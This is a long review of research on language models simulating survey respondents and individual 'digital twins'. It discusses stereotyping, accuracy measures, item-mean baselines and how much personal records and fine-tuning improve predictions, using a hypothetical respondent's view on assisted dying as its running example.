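A better remedy is to make simulated people differ from one another in stable ways. The researchers randomly assigned each one a level of political engagement, a set of priorities among values such as security and tradition, and some departures from the party's usual positions, with more departures for less engaged people. When they compared methods at the same level of consistency, theirs came closest to the real correlations for both open models on all three surveys, though its errors were still larger than the differences between two human samples. This helps someone who wants a realistic simulated population, but it doesn't improve a prediction about Ruth,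 because the simulated woman with her profile departs from the party line on randomly chosen issues, which may not be the ones where Ruth's life has led her to disagree.

Li and colleagues found that models also blur the differences between groups. They asked what the government should do about unauthorised immigrants. The expected match between the models' answers and real ones, weighted to represent the population, was 0.55 for GPT-4 and for all three Llama models. In the unweighted survey, 54.8% of respondents chose the most popular answer, which would let immigrants stay and eventually become citizens if they met certain requirements. So a model could score about 0.55 by giving that answer for everyone, whatever their profile. Predicting the most common answer for each profile would have scored 0.59.

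### The outsider's picture

A model could match a group's average views and its level of disagreement but still misrepresent the group by describing it as outsiders see it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argued in 2025 that language models both misportray and flatten identity groups. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* cites their work and a 2023 paper by Cheng and colleagues among the studies that found simulated groups were flattened or caricatured.

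The worry is plausible because, as Li and colleagues point out, people do not have equal opportunities to put their opinions into the text that models learn from, and some opinions spread more easily than others. There are probably more novels, news features and arguments about elderly rural churchgoers than essays by them. A model trained on such text might be better at giving the reasons that outsiders attribute to Ruth's group than the reasons its members would give.

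To test whether a model recalls stereotypes, a researcher needs answers from members of a group and from outsiders imagining how a member would answer. The researcher then checks which set the model's answers resemble more. Comparing the model only with a survey of the group isn't enough, because outsiders' prejudice and other errors can produce the same wrong average. Free-text answers are the most useful because they show people's reasons, which can differ even when everyone answers "no."

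The survey evidence is suggestive at most. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, the label "woman" led to higher offensiveness ratings, which seems to reflect a common belief about women rather than learning from women's own ratings. But other labels had a similar effect, so the increase may have little to do with beliefs about women in particular. Pew's large errors for Republicans and Black adults fit the outsider account, but they fit several other accounts equally well.

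### Too different or too similar

According to Li and colleagues' summary, a 2025 study by Boelaert and colleagues found that models' answers varied much less between subpopulations than human data did, and that their errors followed no social group's outlook. Boelaert and colleagues called this "machine bias". On their account, the model mainly fails to tell Ruth's group apart from the graduates, rather than caricaturing it. Chen and colleagues say almost the reverse, at least for attitudes tied to identity.

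Part of the conflict comes from the measures, which can lead researchers to correct but seemingly opposite descriptions of the same output. Suppose a model predicts 0.55 for everyone in Ruth's group and 0.45 for every graduate. The gap between the groups is 10 points instead of 40, so a researcher who measures gaps will report that the model flattens differences. But because the predictions never vary within a group, group membership explains all of their variation (η² is 100% instead of 16%). A researcher using that measure will report that the model overstates how much a person's group determines their views.

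The measures can't explain everything, since *Latent-Predisposition Personas* measured the party gap itself and found it too wide. The question also matters. Li and colleagues used the same models and profiles for both of their questions, yet religion greatly changed the answers on abortion, while the answers on immigration were much the same for every profile. A model may have learned a strong association between religion and abortion and only a weak one between religion and immigration. Chat training could also produce uniform answers on some subjects, as Sun and colleagues suspected when 90% of their simulated respondents welcomed racial diversity.

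Party labels come with a familiar set of positions, so including one in a profile makes it easy for the model to give an extreme answer. Without a party label, the model may give its default answer more often. This explanation fits the American results fairly well, but not the 74-point gap between education levels in the world survey, where the profile did not include a party.

Some of the disagreement may also arise because the models' answers are unstable. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (Bisbee and colleagues, 2024) reported that small changes in a prompt's wording altered the distribution of ChatGPT's simulated answers, and that the same prompt gave significantly different results over three months. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, about 10% of the Claude models' predictions in the American survey changed, compared with 1% to 3% when they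 ran the same prompt again. Two teams could therefore reach opposite conclusions about a small group difference if they listed the options in different orders.

None of this shows which way a model will err on a new question. To learn whether a model overstates or understates the difference between Ruth's group and the graduates on assisted dying, someone would have to ask some real people from both groups.

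### Where the errors could come from

The simplest suggestion is that the training text is biased. People write more about typical or striking members of a group than about the ones who don't fit, so a model learns associations stronger than the real ones. Chen and colleagues think their models map a profile to a stereotyped "typical" answer, and they cite earlier work showing that language models encode social associations. But their experiment measured the stereotyping, not its cause. The base models' small gains in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* are some evidence against this explanation, since those models had learned only from text.

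Li and colleagues prefer another explanation, which they call the accuracy-optimisation hypothesis. Suppose a fraction p of a group holds one of two opinions, and the model states that opinion with probability q. Its chance of matching a random member is

r = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

and each increase in q changes r at the rate 2p − 1. Whenever p is above one half, the model does best by always stating the majority opinion. For Ruth's group, saying no 70% of the time gives a 58% chance of a match, and saying no every time gives 70%. A model that learned to maximise matches would therefore erase the minority, even if it knew exactly how large that minority was.

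The algebra is right, but it doesn't describe how models first learn from text. In that stage, a model receives a penalty of −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the word that actually comes next. If 70% of Ruth's group say no, the average penalty is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives "no" a probability of 70%. It rises to 1.39 if the model gives 99%. Learning from text thus rewards a model for matching the actual proportions. Li and colleagues' argument applies better to later training, which rewards a model for a single reply that a person or a grading program approves of.

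That would mean chat training causes much of the exaggeration. The weaker results of the instruction-tuned models in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* support this only indirectly, because that study measured ratings of short texts, not political or moral opinions. The studies by Chen and colleagues and by Li and colleagues tested only chat models, so they can't show whether chat training created the exaggeration or merely failed to remove it. Li and colleagues raise developers' limits on controversial output as another possible cause, but such limits would explain missing opinions more easily than exaggerated gaps.

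The problem has persisted in more capable models so far. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated more than the smaller Haiku 4.5 in both surveys, and GPT-6.1 Sol, which the researchers queried in October 2026, had the widest party gap in its study. A more capable model may have learned the associations better and may apply them more consistently.

The prompt may also contribute. If all a model learns about Ruth is that she is 74, rural and religious, the prompt implies that these facts matter to the question. Chen and colleagues' wording made this explicit by telling the model to answer "based only on this profile". A person given the same instruction might also give these facts too much weight. Yet in *Latent-Predisposition Personas*, reminding the model that real people often don't follow a single party line did not correct the simulated public. A thin profile can't be the whole explanation either,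 because Pew's researchers found exaggerated group differences with digital twins, and Peng and colleagues list stereotyping among five distortions in twins whose prompts could contain hundreds of the person's own answers.

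## The case for predicting from the person's own record

If a model stereotypes Ruth because it has little information beyond her age, religion and schooling, the obvious remedy is to give it more. Her earlier answers or a long interview with her would be individuating evidence (information about her in particular).

The variance identity that defends the group average also supports this view. Let Z stand for the contents of a person's record, and apply the identity inside a group of people who share the profile X:

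Var(Y|X) = E[Var(Y|X,Z) | X] + Var(E[Y|X,Z] | X)

The left-hand side is the lowest expected squared error when predicting from the profile alone, and the first term on the right is the lowest when predicting from the profile and the record together. The last term can't be negative, so adding a record never makes the best possible prediction worse. Suppose records split Ruth's group into two halves, one with a 95% chance of saying no and the other with a 45% chance. The group average is still 70%, but the expected squared error falls from 0.21 to about 0.15. If the records contain nothing relevant to assisted dying, both halves stay at 70% and the error stays at 0.21.

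The proof assumes a predictor that makes the best use of the record. A language model might ignore or misread the useful parts, so experiments are needed to find out whether records help in practice.

### Two-hour interviews

Park and colleagues built their simulations from interviews in which an AI interviewer asked each participant for their life story, then about subjects such as family, race and politics, with follow-up questions. An interview that begins with Ruth's life story would probably cover the last year of her husband's life, which a standard survey would probably miss. The researchers put each transcript in a model's prompt and asked the model to answer the General Social Survey as that person. They dropped 27 survey questions that too closely resembled something the interviewer had asked, which left 150.

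The first version of the study, in 2024, became known for an accuracy of 85%. That figure is the simulation's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency when they retook the survey two weeks later. If Ruth repeats 80 of her 100 answers and her simulation matches 68 of the 100, the ratio is 85%, although the simulation gets 32 answers wrong.

A revision from November 2026 uses a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and gives the plain accuracy first:

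| What the model was given | Answers matched | Divided by people's own 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race, party and ideology | 60.4% | 76% |
| A short self-description by the participant | 59.7% | 75% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| The interview and the survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

The ratio makes every method look good, since even predictions from five attributes reach 76%. A more informative measure is how much a record closes the gap between the demographic simulation and people's own consistency. Interviews alone close 47% of that gap, and interviews with survey answers close 65%.

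People's own consistency isn't an upper limit on a simulation's accuracy either. If Ruth says no nine times out of ten, at random, two of her answers will match 82% of the time, but a simulation that always says no will match her answer 90% of the time. On a few questions in the 2024 analysis, the ratio of the simulation's accuracy to people's own consistency exceeded 100%.

The best evidence for using a person's own record comes from comparing predictions made with and without it. Park and colleagues trained an open model on other participants' answers to the same questions it would have to predict. Given only age, gender, race, party and ideology, the trained model reached 62.2% and a conventional statistical model reached 62.1%. These two quite different methods each had hundreds of real answers to learn from, so their similar results suggest that the five attributes can't support much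 more than 62% on these questions. When the trained model also had the participants' own interviews and survey answers, it reached 75.2%.

The details of the interviews seem to matter. When the researchers reduced each transcript to numbers representing its general meaning and gave those to the statistical model, its accuracy was 61.6%, no better than with demographics. Claude read the full transcripts and was almost eight points more accurate.

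Records also made the simulations fairer by a common measure, the gap in accuracy between the best-predicted and worst-predicted groups. In Park and colleagues' 2024 analysis, using interviews instead of demographics reduced this gap on the General Social Survey from 12.4 points to 7.9 across ideological groups and from 3.3 to 2.1 across racial groups. The gap between men and women was small throughout. In the 2026 analysis, interviews and survey answers together reduced the gap from 6.9 points to 2.7 across education groups and from 7.9 to 5.2 across political views.

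Religious attendance was an exception. The gap between people who attend services more and less often was 2.7 points with demographics and 3.9 with the full record. But people's own consistency also differed by 3.9 points between these groups, so the simulations may have done worse for people whose answers change more. People who had not finished high school were among the hardest to predict, and their answers were among the least stable.

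Three of the researchers later founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of this kind, though they designed the study and collected the data before then.

### Nineteen new studies

Twin-2K-500 uses structured questions instead of a conversation. Of its 500 questions, 279 come from personality tests, 85 measure cognitive abilities, 48 come from experiments on biases in judgment, 40 concern prices, 34 concern economic preferences such as patience, and 14 are demographic. Early digital twins built from people's answers reached 72% accuracy, which is 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers. But those tests repeated known experiments, so the model's training data could have included descriptions of them.

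Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test of the twins in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*. The researchers, most of them at Columbia University, designed 19 studies and registered their plans in advance. Some studies repeated earlier work, while others were unpublished or new. They covered subjects including privacy, luxury goods, political news and hiring, and measured 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to share an article or apply for a job. *Science Advances* published the final version in 2026 as *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. According to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, which carries the journal's press release, 1,784 people took part.

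The researchers compared each twin's answers with those of the person it represented. Their accuracy score is

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the twin's answer and the person's) / (length of the scale)

The twins, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, scored 0.748 on average, compared with 0.629 for random answers. *Synthetic Personalities*, which summarises the results, reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0.734 in the same study with no information about the person and 0.746 with the 14 demographic items. The full record's advantage over demographics was not statistically significant (p = 0.37). Even without personal information, GPT-4.1 achieved about 88% of the twins' improvement over random answers.

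Peng and colleagues got a different result when they measured, for each outcome, whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers. The average correlation was low, at 0.197, but it was higher than with demographics alone, and the correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. The twins needed no one's answers to a new question, whereas a standard machine-learning method would have needed answers from about 180 people to do as well.

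The extra information did little to improve predictions for the population as a whole. The twins' average answer was 0.35 standard deviations from the real average, about as reliable as asking ten people. Their answers varied less than real ones on 154 outcomes, although the variation was closer to the human level with a full record than with demographics.

### How a twin can be accurate about nobody in particular

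Suppose four people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7 and answer 1, 2, 2 and 3. One model predicts 2 for everybody. Its average error is half a point, so its accuracy is 1 − 0.5/6, or 0.92, even though its predictions don't distinguish between the four people. Another model predicts 2, 3, 3 and 4. Its predictions are in the right order and have a correlation of 1 with the answers, but each is one point too high, so its accuracy is only 0.83.

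A model can gain accuracy by knowing the item mean, the average human answer to a question. Correlation across people depends only on deviations from that mean. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with an outcome called "lack of control", from a study of how emotional cues affect people. With demographics, the correlation was 0.105 and the accuracy was 0.892. With the full record, the correlation rose to 0.555, but the accuracy only to 0.907.

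The demographic twins' predictions barely distinguished one person from another, yet they missed by an average of only 10.8% of the scale. This is possible only if most people gave similar answers, which left little room for accuracy to improve. Using the full record reduced the average miss to 9.3%, a cut of about a seventh.

A formula shows how much improvement to expect. If an analyst adjusts a twin's answers in the best straight-line way, the typical error is

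error = σ × √(1 − r²)

where σ is the standard deviation of people's answers and r is the correlation. Predicting the item mean for everyone gives an error of σ. With r = 0.555, the error falls to 83% of that. With r = 0.197, the average in the mega-study, it falls only to 98%. So the two measures conflict less than they seem to. The twins did pick up real differences between people, but too faintly to make a prediction about any one person much better.

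Results also depend on which correlation a study reports. Peng and colleagues calculated correlations across people for each question, while Park and colleagues, in 2024, calculated them across questions for each person. A model can score well on the second kind by predicting which items people generally rate higher. The revised version of Park and colleagues' paper reports both kinds for a set of economic games. Interview simulations had a correlation of 0.48 with each person's pattern of choices across the games, but the correlation across people within a single game was 0.11.

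The General Social Survey includes a question very close to Ruth's, on whether the law should let doctors end the life of an incurably ill patient who asks for it. In the 2024 analysis, simulations matched 74% of people's answers to it, but a model that always gave the more popular answer might have come close to that. The correlation of 0.35 is better evidence that the simulations captured something about individuals, though it is modest.

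A good correlation may be enough for a market researcher who wants to know which customers are keenest on a product. It isn't enough for Ruth, because a twin could correctly rank her as more open to assisted dying than Joan and still be wrong about whether each of them supports it.

### Which records help

Records added more than 12 points in one study and almost nothing in the other, partly because the studies scored predictions differently. On the General Social Survey, a prediction usually has to match the person's answer exactly. The mega-study gave partial credit for near misses, so safe predictions in the middle of the scale scored well.

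The choice of model affects accuracy less than the person's record does. In Park and colleagues' comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 was about four points more accurate than the older GPT-4o, and the record improved both models' accuracy by about the same amount.

A more likely explanation is how closely the record relates to the question. The interviews and survey answers covered many of the same topics as the questions the simulations had to answer, whereas Twin-2K-500 consists largely of personality and ability tests and the mega-study asked about things like news articles and job adverts. Park and colleagues found the same limit in their own data, where interviews and survey answers did not improve predictions of how people played economic games for real money. The correlation between the predictions and each person's pattern of choices fell from 0.56 with demographics to 0.45 with the full record.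 They warn that a long interview about fashion would not be worth conducting if the task concerned exercise.

*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, from November 2025, compared the two kinds of information directly. It used votes by 5,775 members of an online debating site on propositions such as "Euthanasia should be legal". The researchers gave nine open models the oldest 80% of each member's positions and had them predict the newest 20%. They removed earlier positions that were nearly identical to the ones being tested. Scores are macro F1, which weights agreement and disagreement equally, so a model can't score well by always choosing the more common answer. Chance performance is about 50.

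| Subject | No information | Demographics | Earlier positions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 50.5 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 57.8 |
| Politics | 50.1 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 58.5 |
| Sports | 46.4 | 48.4 | 52.3 | 51.8 |
| Entertainment | 50.2 | 48.8 | 51.8 | 51.1 |

Overall, a person's earlier positions helped prediction only slightly more than their demographics did. In politics they helped slightly less, though "demographics" here included the person's political ideology and religious outlook. In sports and entertainment, where background is a poor guide to taste, earlier positions helped more, and adding demographics to them lowered the score, which could not happen if the predictor made the best use of its evidence.

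These models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the records contained little information. Members had an average of 16 earlier positions, many of them irrelevant to the question. For example, the model had to predict whether one member thought God was needed to explain the universe. That member's record included views on whether mythical animals exist and whether the X-Men would beat the Avengers in a fight, but it also included two opinions about God and faith.

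*Synthetic Personalities*, from June 2026, tested much longer records. Its twins represent 500 people in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run since 1984. Three open models received 38 background items and up to 728 other answers about each person, then predicted the answers to 183 further questions. Using the full record instead of the background items alone raised accuracy by 5.2 points on average and correlation by 0.22. The best accuracy was 78.8%, up from 74.8% for the same set-up with only background items. The best correlation was 0.590, up from 0.299.

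The full record added 8.6 points on the third of questions that were hardest for a model to predict with no information about the person, and 2.2 points on the easiest third. Many people differ from the most common answer on the hard questions, so the larger gain there is consistent with records correcting stereotypes.

The amount of information seemed to matter more than which answers were included. The first 182 answers did not improve accuracy, and most of the gain came from the next 364. Choosing questions on which people differ widely worked no better than choosing them at random. With the full record, all three models were more accurate when given the original questions and answers instead of a written summary.

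A correlation of 0.590 is three times the average in the mega-study, but it is little evidence that a model can predict opinions, because only about seven of the 183 test questions concerned attitudes, values or personality. About 41 were about migration and integration, and 30 were about housing and household equipment. If someone's record shows that they rent a flat and arrived in Germany in 2022, a model can work out many other facts about them without knowing what they think.

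### Drift back to the group

A twin can be inaccurate without stereotyping. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* tests for stereotyping by comparing each twin's answers with the real person's and with those of a second twin given only the person's demographics. The full twins agreed more often with the demographic twins than with the real people, which the researchers count as stereotyping. As Scimex explains it, a twin would answer as an average woman instead of the individual woman it represented.

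Park and colleagues applied the same measure to their own simulations. Those given only an interview leaned slightly towards the group, matching the demographic simulation's answer 72% of the time and the person's answer 69% of the time. The result was the same with survey answers alone. Simulations given both leaned towards the person, matching the person's answer 73% of the time and the demographic simulation's answer 69% of the time.

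This measure can make a twin look more prejudiced than it is. Both simulations come from the same model, so they may agree because they share default answers that have nothing to do with the group. When the researchers ran Claude 200 times with no information, it gave the same answer every time on 83% of the questions. Agreeing with the group is also appropriate when the record contains nothing relevant to the question.

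A fairer test uses only the answers where the twin and the demographic simulation disagree. On those answers, simulations with a record matched the person 59% to 64% of the time, while the demographic simulation matched 24% to 27% of the time.

The results are less encouraging for the roughly 40% of questions on which real people departed from the demographic answer. The published percentages imply that the best simulations gave the person's own answer to these questions about half the time, the group's answer about 40% of the time, and another wrong answer the rest of the time. Simulations based on an interview alone gave the person's answer about 40% of the time. Some of these departures are noise that no record could predict. When the researchers counted only answers that people gave on both occasions, the best simulations' lean towards the person grew from 3.6 points to 7.6.

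Supporters of digital twins can fairly say that a person's own record, when relevant to the question, makes predictions more accurate, especially for people who differ from their group, and that no amount of training on demographics has matched it. Simulated publics are also more ideologically consistent than real ones, and records reduce this exaggeration. The average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26 among real participants, 0.57 in the demographic simulations, and 0.38 in the simulations with interviews and survey answers.

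Critics can point out that 0.38 is still much too high, and that these simulations drew on two hours of conversation and well over a hundred survey answers. Few people will ever have a record like that. A hospital trying to decide what an unconscious patient would want is more likely to have a record like those in Twin-2K-500, with plenty of information about the person and very little about the decision. With that kind of record, a twin may predict hardly better than the demographic profile it was meant to replace.

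## How much of a view is left once averages are removed

When a digital twin predicts someone's answers little better than a demographic profile does, the model may be missing something about the person, or there may be very little more to find. Zaller and Feldman proposed that people answer surveys by averaging whatever comes to mind. If so, how one person's answer differs from everyone else's might depend mostly on circumstances such as whether the survey call came just after a funeral. An average would then be the best available guess about that person, and no interview could improve on it.

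*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) tested this possibility on four public datasets. In one, the same people answered the same questions twice. More than half of the variation around the average persisted both times, and the language model failed to predict most of it.

### The item-mean baseline

Predicting the item mean (a question's average human answer) for everybody is a useful baseline because it uses no information about any individual. Ahn and colleagues computed the mean from four-fifths of the participants at a time and tested it on the remaining fifth, so that nobody's own answer affected the prediction for them. They scored the baseline the same way as each language model's predictions, with 100 meaning exact agreement.

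| Dataset and model | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Deviation variance the model explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-study of digital twins, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| 2016 American election survey, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 (210 social science experiments), a fine-tuned Qwen model | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The item mean was more accurate in all four datasets. Ahn and colleagues used Twin-2K-500 to reconstruct the original test in which digital twins had first seemed successful. The twins reached 89% of people's own consistency, but the item mean reached 92.6%.

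The comparison favors the item mean in one respect, because computing it requires real answers to the question, which the models didn't have. This baseline therefore can't predict answers to a new question. The models also lost accuracy by getting the averages wrong. In the mega-study, GPT-4.1's average answer to a question was typically 8.6 points away from the human average.

The last column of the table removes most of this problem. Ahn and colleagues subtracted the human item mean from each person's answer and from the model's prediction. They then squared the correlation between the real and predicted deviations to get the share of deviation variance that the model explains. Predicting the item mean for everyone scores zero on this measure. Subtracting the model's own average from its predictions instead raises the mega-study figure slightly, from 4.4% to 5.7%.

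Few researchers had made this comparison. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on using language models in place of human participants. Of the 52 empirical papers that supported the practice, 35 checked nothing stricter than averages, 11 also checked the spread or shape of the answers, and six compared predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions. None of the six reported an item-mean baseline. The reviewed papers are not a random sample of the field, since Ahn and colleagues added some after their search. But the six include the original interview study by Park and colleagues and Twin-2K-500, which did much to establish the idea of a digital twin. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) gives a similar warning about predicting personality scores, where many models had low average errors even though their predictions varied little from person to person.

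### Separating signal from noise

A model that explains 5% of the variation in deviations might be doing badly, or it might be explaining nearly all the variation that can be explained. It takes two answers from each person to tell which.

Write d₁ for a person's deviation from the item mean on the first occasion and d₂ for their deviation on the second. Each is the sum of a stable signal s, which is the same both times, and noise, which is not:

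d₁ = s + e₁ and d₂ = s + e₂

If the noise on each occasion is unrelated to the signal and to the noise on the other, then the only thing the two deviations share is s. Their correlation is therefore

Var(s) / (Var(s) + Var(e))

which is the stable share of the variance. If deviations were pure noise, people who gave unusually high answers the first time would be no more likely than anyone else to do so the second time, and the correlation would be zero.

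The last wave of Twin-2K-500 repeated questions from earlier waves, a median of about four weeks later. Across 49 questions with ordered answer scales, the correlation between people's deviations from the average at the two times was 0.612. So 61.2% of the variance in deviations is stable, and the rest is noise. A perfect model of everyone's stable signal would explain all of the stable share, while GPT-4.1-mini, given each person's record, explained 5.3% of the total variance.

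Ahn and colleagues then divided the stable signal into two parts. The first is a person's general tendency to give higher or lower answers than others to almost every question, measured as their average deviation across questions. The second is their stance on each particular question, measured as the stable deviation that remains. The general tendency accounted for 6.4 of the 61.2 points, and stances on particular questions for 54.8. Knowing that Ruth usually gives low ratings would therefore be much less informative to a model than knowing where she stands on assisted dying.

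The model recovered about 32% of the general tendency but only 10% of the question-specific signal. People's own earlier answers, which the model never saw, recovered 88% and 58%, respectively. These figures fell short of 100% because the earlier answers are themselves noisy. A single earlier answer that correlates at 0.612 with a later one explains 0.612², or about 37%, of the variance in later deviations, compared with a ceiling of 61.2%. Averaging several answers from the same person would come closer to that ceiling.

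So people do have stable individual views that a model can miss, at least in the sense that they keep giving similar answers for a month. The interviewer who predicts that Ruth will repeat Friday's answer is using information that the model mostly fails to infer from the rest of her record.

### Where the group average fits

Ahn and colleagues' model does not include groups. It therefore counts a prediction based only on how rural churchgoers feel about assisted dying as recovering part of Ruth's question-specific signal. Dividing that signal again, into the part she shares with people who have her profile and the part that is her own, shows the overlap. This second division is not in their model, and the numbers below are invented.

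Suppose the firm asks people to rate their support for assisted dying from 0 to 100. The average is 50 in Ruth's region, 35 among people with her profile and 65 among the young graduates. For simplicity, assume general tendencies cancel out within each group.

| | Ruth | Joan |
|---|---|---|
| Item mean | 50 | 50 |
| General tendency to give high or low ratings | −4 | +6 |
| Group's stance on this question | −15 | −15 |
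| Own stance beyond the group's | −11 | −31 |
| Noise on the day | +8 | +2 |
| Answer | 28 | 12 |

If the firm rang Ruth again a month later and the noise were −5, she would answer 15. Her stable position is 20, and her two answers fall on either side of it. Ahn and colleagues' method would put her question-specific signal at −26, the sum of the group's −15 and her own −11.

An analyst who knows only the item mean predicts 50 for Ruth and misses by 22 points. Using her profile, he predicts 35 and misses by only 7, though he knows nothing else about her. Joan has the same profile, so he also predicts 35 for her and misses by 23. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) describes the same limit in a study of what people eat. Its simulations could produce unbiased estimates for a population but could not distinguish between individuals with identical profiles.

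In real data, group membership usually explains less than it does in this example. Ahn and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hu and Collier in which persona variables explained less than 10% of the variance in human answers for many tasks. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) found an even weaker effect in a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees, who answered 68 questions about their work and their attitudes to change. The baseline forecast each person's answers from how often other respondents chose each option. A regression that also used eleven profile items, such as age, education, job level and sector, improved these forecasts by only 1.0%. Fourteen language models that assign a probability to each possible answer all did worse than the baseline. The regression was fitted to only 163 people, and employees may differ less by background on questions about work than voters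 do on questions about abortion. Still, if profiles explain less than a tenth of the variation and roughly 60% of it is stable, most of the stable variation must be between people who share a profile.

### What a fuller record adds

The mega-study's researchers released predictions made with different amounts of information about each person, so Ahn and colleagues could see how much each addition helped. They used the same model, GPT-4.1, at temperature zero, which makes it give its most likely answer.

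| Information about the person | Deviation variance explained | Question-specific signal recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 0.21 points |
| Demographics, including party and ideology | 2.19% | 3.11 points |
| Full record | 4.44% | 4.31 points |

The full record doubled the variance explained, and most of the gain came from predicting people's general tendencies, where recovery rose from zero to 1.55 points. For their stances on particular questions, the full record recovered 4.31 points, but demographics alone had already recovered 3.11. If the model kept using the same group differences once it had the full record, roughly 70% of what it recovered about those stances came from demographics.

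The records contained usable information that the language models did not extract. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a standard statistical method for handling many predictors at once, to the same records. It explained 9.00% of the deviation variance in the mega-study, about twice as much as GPT-4.1, and 15.35% in Twin-2K-500, nearly three times as much as GPT-4.1-mini. The regression had an advantage because it had learned from other participants' answers to the same questions, but it could not have done this well if the records had held no more than the models extracted. Still, 9% and 15% are far below 61%, so the records probably also lacked most of the relevant information.

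With the full record, GPT-5, DeepSeek and two versions of Gemini, all from 2025, explained between 2.2% and 3.4% in the mega-study, less than GPT-4.1 did. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared successive releases up to October 2026 and found that none of the newest was clearly better than its predecessors, while five of ten were clearly worse. However, their score measures how closely a whole simulated sample resembles a human one, so it doesn't show whether the latest models are better at predicting individuals.

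Reorganising a person's survey record improves predictions slightly. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, had a model rewrite 100 people's Twin-2K-500 records under three headings: background, how the person makes decisions, and what the person values and prefers. Accuracy rose by about 1.2 points compared with the raw record, mostly on questions about whether to buy a product at a given price. The last section produced most of the gain. Allowing the model to draw bolder inferences about the person made no detectable difference.

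### Why fine-tuning made individual predictions worse

Another remedy is fine-tuning, which means training a model further, here on real people's answers. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier survey answers and then had it predict the mega-study. Simulated people are usually criticized for being too alike, and fine-tuning reduced this problem, raising the typical spread of predictions for a question from 63% of the human spread to 93%. But the question-specific signal that the model recovered fell from 4.31 points to 1.71. The drop was larger for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on Twin-2K-500, from 5.67 points to 0.52.

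The formula for recovery shows how both things can happen. Leaving aside constants, it is

(covariance of predictions with answers)² / (variance of predictions)

If fine-tuning spread the predictions out without making them follow real people any more closely, the covariance would stay the same, the variance would grow, and recovery would be multiplied by (0.63/0.93)², falling from 4.31 points to about 2.0. The actual figure, 1.71, is close to that. The calculation is rough because 63% and 93% are medians across questions, but it suggests that nearly all the added variety in the mega-study was unrelated to the people being predicted. The same calculation for Twin-2K-500 gives a fall to about 3.7 points. The actual fall was much larger, so that model also lost most of its useful signal.

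The mega-study model ran at temperature zero, so the extra variety must have come largely from the model reacting more strongly to differences between people's records, rather than from random guessing. A likely explanation is that fine-tuning taught the model links between details and answers that held for the training questions but not for new ones. Results from SocSci210 fit this explanation. A version of Qwen fine-tuned on 170 of its studies explained 7.57% of the deviation variance in those studies and 0.73% in 40 others. GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training, explained 1.50% and 1.77%, respectively.

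Other experiments also show that fine-tuning can correct the spread of answers. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), about 3,000 training examples were enough to bring the diversity of four models' answers close to the human level on three opinion surveys. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models were better at ranking questions by how much people disagree but no better at ranking them by average answer.

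*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), however, found that the usual kinds of fine-tuning on the World Values Survey narrowed the spread of predictions while raising accuracy by 8 to 15 points. Its most accurate model kept only half of the human variation. A model can match more answers by moving its predictions towards the most common one, so higher accuracy there doesn't imply better knowledge of individuals, just as wider spread didn't in the mega-study.

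Collecting some real answers can correct a twin's average error but cannot supply information about individuals that its predictions lack, according to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026). The paper reconstructed 12 behavioural studies from Twin-2K-500 and found that twins could reproduce an average effect while giving little indication of who differed from it. Ahn and colleagues report that the median correlation between twins and people in that work was 0.028.

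### How far the result reaches

A model recovers a tenth of the question-specific signal on average across 49 very different questions, most of which were not about opinions. Ten asked people how much they supported a policy, and ten asked them to guess how much of the public supported it. According to Toubia's list of the repeated tasks, the rest came from experiments on judgment. They included rating the risks and benefits of things such as bicycles and judging how likely it was that a woman who fit a certain description was a bank teller.

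| Question-specific signal, in points of deviation variance | Present in people's answers | Recovered by their earlier answers | Recovered by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for ten policies | 55.7 | 38.8 | 13.4 |
| Guesses about public support | 33.9 | 15.8 | 1.5 |
| Remaining 29 questions | 49.7 | 25.6 | 0.4 |

The model recovered about a quarter of the signal on policy questions but less than a hundredth on the remaining questions, although people's answers to those were nearly as distinctive. Assisted dying is a policy question, so the policy figure is the better guide to how well a model with a good record might predict Ruth's first answer.

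Some of that quarter probably comes from party and ideology, which the records included. The election survey shows how much such labels can matter. When GPT-3 predicted each of people's answers from their other answers, it explained 21% of the deviation variance for ideology and 19% for party, but 0.05% for patriotism.

Records more closely related to the question can do better than any in Ahn and colleagues' datasets. Park and colleagues' trained model gained 13 points from interviews and survey answers, which a predictor that relied on averages could not have done. "Item-mean surrogate" therefore fairly describes the twins that Ahn and colleagues tested, but not every twin.

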